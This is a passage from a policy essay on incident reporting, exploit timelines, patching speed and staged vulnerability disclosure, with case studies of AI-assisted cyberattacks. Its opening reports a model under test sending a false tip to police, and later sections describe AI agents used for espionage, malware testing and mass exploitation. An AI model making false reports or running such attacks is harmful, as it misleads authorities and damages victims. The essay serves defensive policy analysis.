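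Requiring developers to report by a deadline may speed up reporting less than expected. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline that started at discovery could have saved some days, but it would not have shortened the two months before anyone at the company knew about the tip. Better monitoring would have helped more, and a reporting law can encourage that only if it also requires developers to keep and check logs.

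Evidence from other fields is stronger, though it doesn't fully apply to reports made to CISA. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to tell people about stolen data. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft from such breaches by about 6 percent. But those notices went to people who could protect themselves by cancelling a card, while a report to CISA helps a waterworks only if CISA turns it into a warning.

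Voluntary reporting can work well when the law protects it, as it does in aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers have sent NASA roughly two million confidential reports of errors and close calls since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. Airlines must still report accidents, but the voluntary system collects close calls that a requirement would probably miss, because only the people involved know about them.

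The same division would suit AI and critical sectors. Organizations should have to send a short notice when an incident actually harms an outsider, while near misses are better reported through a protected voluntary channel. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to tell Hugging Face and one agency what its models had reached and whom to call, within 24 hours of discovering the July attack. Its engineers could have taken another month to explain why the attack happened.

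## Does a warning arrive in time to be used?

Even a report filed within 24 hours helps a waterworks only if the resulting warning arrives before the attackers do. In a widely quoted estimate from March 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident response company, found that attackers had begun exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch existed (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). This figure is easy to misread as proof that warnings come too late to help.

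### Exploits that come before patches

Mandiant counts the days from a flaw's patch to the first known attack on it, so a positive number means the patch came first. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives averages of 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five for 2023. Cisco gives the same figures for 2018 and 2023 but describes them as the time since a flaw's publication, which may not be the day its patch came out.

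The averages are based on small samples, because Mandiant can count only flaws with a known attack. There were 138 of these for 2023 and 112 for 2024. The 2024 count comes from *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a report by Qualys, which sells patching software. The date of the first attack is also uncertain, because victims may not notice it or may keep it private. The true gap could be even worse for defenders.

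However, attacks before a patch are not new. In *Think Fast*, an early Mandiant analysis, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) found that attackers had used 58 percent of the 60 flaws studied from 2018 and 2019 before a patch came out. In 2023 the share was 70 percent, which is a real increase but a much smaller change than the fall in the average.

The average time from patch to first attack can also be negative even when operators had time to patch most of the flaws. Suppose attackers first use four flaws ten days after their patches and a fifth flaw 75 days before its patch. The average is −7 days, but a warning on the day of the patch would have come in time for four of the five. Attacks as early as the fifth do happen, and Qualys lists a Windows flaw that attackers used 182 days before anyone disclosed it.

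The first attack also doesn't hit everyone. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before it had a patch, and three more did so afterwards. A warning on the day of the patch came too late for the first victims but could still have protected a hospital that one of the later groups attacked.

Mandiant's figure is weak evidence about the effect of AI because it covers 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview existed. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and blamed most of them on human and systemic failures. In September, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation began within a week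 of a flaw's disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. A large bank can do a lot in a week, and some slower operators also have time to respond in the other 29 percent of cases.

The most dramatic figures, which come from a website called Zero Day Clock, are also the least trustworthy. They show the time to exploit a flaw falling from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that one page of the site measures the time to a confirmed attack, while another measures the time until an exploit becomes available, which is a very different event. Few people kept records of exploited flaws in 2018, so the early figures are especially weak. The site also counted 320 flaws that attackers used before disclosure in 2024, while VulnDB, a commercial database, counted 89. Jericho works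 on VulnDB and so has an interest in the comparison, but the inconsistent definitions are a serious problem regardless.

### How long patching takes

Organisations typically take nine, 43 or 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are already using, depending on the source. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports nine days, using Qualys data. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports 43 days, up from 32 the year before, citing the telecommunications company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports 87 days, citing the credit rating company Moody's.

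Cyentia, a security research firm, is sceptical of all such repair-time figures because they are hard to calculate and their publishers rarely explain their method. One common problem is that an organisation can't record a repair time for a flaw it hasn't repaired. If a hospital fixes half its machines in nine days and never fixes the rest, its records will show a typical repair time of nine days.

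A better measure is the share of vulnerable systems that remain unpatched after a given time. Qualys calculated this from more than a billion records covering over 10,000 organisations, counting from the day CISA added each flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. In 2025, 85 percent of vulnerable systems were still unpatched on that day, 63 percent a week later, 33 percent after three weeks and 12 percent after 90 days.

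Patching also got slower in 2025 because organisations had more flaws to fix. Abbasi reports that 35 percent of systems were still unpatched after 28 days, up from 27 percent in 2024, even though organisations closed more flaws than in any earlier year. Verizon's researchers likewise put more blame on organisations' growing inability to keep up than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Verizon's data end in October 2025, so the many flaws that AI found in 2026 added to this backlog.

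Some sectors fix flaws faster than others, but the ranking changes from flaw to flaw. Tenable (2025) compared how long industries took to fix 17 flaws in equipment at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls. Financial companies fixed one flaw in 45 days on average, while most industries needed more than 100. Telecommunications companies fixed another in 12 days, and health care was second at 71. Energy companies, utilities, and shipping and transport companies were among the slowest to fix a Cisco flaw, but shipping and transport companies were the fastest to fix a group of flaws in Juniper equipment. These averages come from Tenable's own data and don't show water utilities separately. A waterworks that can't afford a scanner probably takes longer to fix flaws than any sector in the comparison.

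How quickly organisations patch a flaw may depend more on the type of equipment than on the sector. Qualys found that organisations typically patched laptops and similar machines within 14 days, but took 232 days to patch a flaw in Cisco's network equipment. Patching operational technology can take even longer, because operators have to test the patch and find a time to stop the machinery.

Urgency also affects how quickly operators fix flaws. When a flaw in FortiManager, a tool for controlling many firewalls at once, became public in 2024, attackers were already using it. Even the slowest industries fixed it in about a week on average. Operators can therefore move quickly when they understand that a flaw is dangerous and the repair is manageable, which is one reason to issue warnings that single out a few flaws.

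Many warnings go unused. Attackers first exploited a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic software 71 days after its disclosure, when a patch had been available for about two months. The average organisation took 242 days to fix it. Better intelligence would have been little help to organisations that were already ignoring an available patch.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a head start helps. A bank fixes half of its remaining exposed systems every seven days, and a utility fixes half of its own every 90 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is the number of days each takes to fix half.

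A week after the bank and the utility start, 50 percent of the bank's systems and 95 percent of the utility's are still exposed. Starting 14 days earlier would give both of them 21 days by that point instead of 7. The table compares this head start with working twice as fast.

| | Bank, a week after the patch | Utility, a week after the patch | Utility, 90 days after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
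| Starts on the day of the patch | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Starts 14 days earlier | 13% | 85% | 45% |
| Starts on the day of the patch but works twice as fast | 25% | 90% | 25% |

The same advance warning cuts the bank's exposure by about 38 percentage points but the utility's by only 10, because the bank has the staff to act on it.

In the first two weeks, the head start helps the utility more than working faster does, but after that it helps less. Working faster also helps with every flaw, including those nobody warned about. This supports putting a small utility's basic security first, unless an attack is expected within days.

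Several of the model's assumptions favour warnings. One is that defenders can act 14 days before the patch comes out, which requires an early copy of the patch or another way to protect the system. Another is that the early notice doesn't leak. The model also measures exposure relative to the patch's release, although attackers may start earlier. If they start a week before the patch, as in Mandiant's average, a 14-day head start gives defenders only seven days before the first attack. By then the bank would still have 50 percent of its systems exposed and the utility 95 percent.

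A constant halving time is also too simple. Qualys' figures imply that organisations halved their exposure about every 16 days in the first three weeks, but only about every 47 days after that, presumably because they left the hardest systems until last. The model therefore underestimates how long the last systems take to fix. It also treats every system as equally important, although an attacker may need only one. If the bank starts with 1,000 exposed systems, the remaining 13 percent is still about 125 systems that an attacker could use.

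The utility can do much better if the recommended response is something other than a patch. Suppose it can disconnect half of its remaining exposed controllers from the internet every seven days. Its exposure then falls as quickly as the bank's, and the 14-day warning is just as useful. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec argues in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) that organisations should now assume attackers will exploit a flaw before they can patch it, as small operators have had to assume for years.

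More warnings won't help an operator that is already behind on patching. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, compares the problem to an economy in which prices rise while output stands still, because defenders receive more and more alerts but can't fix any more flaws. Abbasi's figures suggest that effort alone isn't enough. In 2025 organisations patched 30 percent more systems before CISA listed the flaw than they had the year before, but the share patched that early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent because the total had grown faster.

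A good warning can shorten the list of flaws an operator has to fix urgently. Of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, Qualys counted 357, or 0.74 percent, that were remotely exploitable, had working exploit code and were being used by attackers. If an operator could safely leave most of the others until its next planned shutdown, it would have far more time for those 357, and a small utility probably runs only a few of the affected products.

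### Telling defenders without telling attackers

Starting 14 days early means telling someone about a flaw before the public knows, and each additional person who knows could leak it. Suppose each organisation told has a 1 percent chance of leaking the flaw, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 percent if ten organisations know and 63 percent if 100 know. If 50,000 water systems were told, a leak would be almost certain.

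AI has made even partial leaks dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of it, before the public patch was available. The software developer Simon Willison said this seemed incompatible with the way open-source projects keep new flaws secret. A case from October shows that the worry is realistic. Two serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs most websites, leaked before their patch. Decoy servers that Amazon runs to catch attackers recorded attempts to exploit the flaws 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure, according to Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article from a venture capital firm.

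Releasing a patch also reveals the flaw, as the public repair of Copy Fail did. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to write exploits for new flaws within minutes. But withholding the patch is worse, because it leaves everyone exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently.

Whether the patch or the exploit code comes out first seems to matter a great deal. An older study, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, compared how quickly several hundred organisations fixed flaws with how quickly attacks on those flaws spread. Defenders were usually ahead if the patch came out before any exploit code. If the exploit code came first, attacks came an average of 47 days earlier and defenders lost most of their advantage. This correlation may not be causal, because people may publish exploits early for flaws that attackers already want. Mandiant's analysis of 2023 found no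 consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, and 72 percent of flaws with public exploit code had no known attacks. Publishing the patch first is still safer whichever finding is right, because it gives operators a chance to act.

Researchers, software makers and governments have three main ways to manage the order in which people learn about a flaw. They can set a fixed deadline for publishing it, share it under embargo with a chosen group, or notify people in stages.

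A fixed deadline stops a software maker from delaying a fix forever, but it is hard to choose the number of days. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) reported indirect evidence that 45 and 60 days might be too short to be practical, at a time when common deadlines ranged from 45 to 182 days. Anthropic plans to allow 30 days for serious flaws from January. AI can now help write patches, which makes a shorter deadline more reasonable than it was in 2011, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to test them.

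Deadlines also tend to suit software makers and operators that patch quickly better than operators that patch slowly. In the worked example, about 5 percent of the bank's systems would still be exposed at the end of Anthropic's usual 30-day wait after a patch, compared with 79 percent of the utility's. Waiting for the utility to finish patching could take more than a year, and by then attackers would probably have worked out the flaw from the patch.

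An embargo lets a group prepare together before a flaw becomes public. It works best when the members are the people who have to write, test and distribute the repair. If membership depends on a fee instead, as in some industry hubs, small operators are left out. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of members, so an embargo that included every hospital couldn't be kept secret.

Staged notice is meant to give each group only what it needs. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a common pump controller. The researcher first gives the manufacturer the full details. Once the manufacturer has a draft patch, it tells the contractors who maintain most of the controllers, so they can test the patch on spare equipment. Water utilities then get an instruction they can carry out without knowing about the flaw, and a second notice when the patch is ready. The technical details are released after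 that.

The instruction to utilities could itself help attackers find the flaw. If it named one model of controller, an attacker could set an AI agent to search that model's software. Telling utilities to take all controllers off the internet would be safer, because that is good advice at any time and so reveals little about the flaw.

Staged notice, with a fixed deadline in case the manufacturer stalls, seems the best of the three for small operators. Someone has to run it, and when Gold Eagle launched, its managers were still working out how to send such notices. If a stage is missing, a flaw can become public before everyone has a fix, as Copy Fail did for some Linux distributions.

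### Four attacks that used AI

Attackers may be inside a network for weeks before the victim knows. In 2025, 52 percent of the organisations whose breaches Mandiant investigated found the first evidence themselves, 34 percent heard from an outsider and 14 percent heard from the attacker, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Organisations that found the intrusion themselves typically did so after about nine days, while those that heard from outsiders typically learned of it after 25 days, up from 11 the year before. Four recent attacks that used AI show how much the timing of a warning depends on who is watching for the attack.

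In mid-September 2025, Anthropic was monitoring use of its model and noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts involved, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number. Anthropic disclosed the campaign publicly in November, two months after it first noticed the activity.

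A faster public warning would probably not have saved the organisations the group had already entered, though notifying them directly could have limited how much the group stole. Other organisations had more to gain, because the group could have continued with another developer's model, and for two months most defenders didn't know to look for it. Anthropic could have sent the group's addresses privately to ISACs in September, while they were still current, and published the full account later. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic shared anything privately.

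Much less is known about the February 2026 case from GAO's report, in which an unskilled attacker got into devices with stolen passwords. GAO drew the case from industry reporting, and its summary doesn't include who noticed the attack first or when the devices' owners found out. The attacker used more than one AI service, so several AI developers may each have seen part of the attack.

A warning could have worked very well here because the passwords came from earlier incidents, and someone could have told their owners to change them well before the attack. Changing a password takes minutes and needs no patch. But the advice to use a second login check was already years old, which suggests at least some of the victims lacked time or staff more than information.

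GAO's June 2026 case, in which AI agents tested malicious code against security products, was at an earlier stage. In its summary, GAO does not say who discovered the testing or whom they told, and it describes no victims. The makers of the security products could have used a warning to improve their detection before the code reached anyone, whereas a hospital couldn't have done anything with it. Warning those few companies might have protected thousands of their customers, as long as the warning arrived before the attackers finished testing.

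The fastest of the four attacks began on 31 August 2026. According to Ezra and Zhang, one person directed a few hundred AI agents at servers running print-management software that many schools use. The agents exploited two flaws that had been public for four days. They broke into the first real victim less than four hours after they started, and the next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

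No developer could have raised the alarm, because the attacker used an open-weight model. One victim could not have warned the next within those 26 seconds either. The only useful warning was the public disclosure four days earlier. If organizations had patched at the bank's pace in the worked example, 67 percent of exposed systems would still have been vulnerable when the attack began. At the utility's pace, the figure would have been 97 percent. Few schools are likely to patch as fast as a bank, but most could have switched off a print server or disconnected it from the internet for a few days if someone had clearly told them to.

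### Does sharing reduce breaches?

There is very little direct evidence of how many attacks are prevented by sharing threat information, although almost everyone in this field believes that it prevents them. Several experts told GAO that insufficient data sharing was a key challenge, but that is an informed opinion, not a measurement. The totals that CISA and industry groups publish don't show how many break-ins were prevented.

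Simply comparing members of an ISAC with non-members would be misleading. Members tend to have more security staff, who would prevent some attacks even without the ISAC. Members may also detect more of the attacks they suffer, which would make them look less secure than organisations that never notice. Because these errors have opposite effects, a researcher couldn't tell whether the comparison overstated or understated the benefit of sharing.

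Much of the difference in how quickly organisations patch can come from the recipient of a warning. Qualys describes some organisations that regularly fix dangerous flaws before CISA lists them. Abbasi writes that they work from the same public notices as everyone else, so better access to information can't fully explain their speed. They rank flaws and have people who act on the ranking.

The 2015 sharing law lapsed for six weeks, making sharing legally riskier for everyone on the same day. This could have been a natural experiment, but the lapse was probably too short to show an effect on breaches.

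A 2014 experiment gives better evidence that warnings change what defenders do. Three weeks after a serious flaw called Heartbleed became public, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues looked for servers that were still vulnerable. They emailed a randomly chosen half of the administrators responsible and emailed the rest later. After about eight days, roughly 40 percent of the first group had started patching, compared with 27 percent of the second. Because the groups were chosen at random, differences in staff or budget are unlikely to explain the gap.

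Heartbleed had already been in the news for weeks, so the administrators in the experiment didn't need to be told that the flaw existed. The email seems to have helped by telling them that their own machines had it. Britain's Early Warning service works on the same principle. However, the experiment measured patching rather than break-ins, and 60 percent of recipients still hadn't acted. The state laws on data breach notices did reduce harm, but by warning individuals rather than operators.

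WaterISAC or CISA could run a similar test today. Suppose a scan finds 400 utilities with exposed controllers, and staff can phone 100 of them a week. Staff would email all 400 at once and use a lottery to set the order of the calls. If, after a week, 60 of the 100 utilities called had disconnected their controllers, compared with 90 of the 300 still waiting, the calls would have raised the rate from 30 to 60 percent. No utility would lose a warning it would otherwise have received, because staff couldn't have phoned all 400 in the first week.
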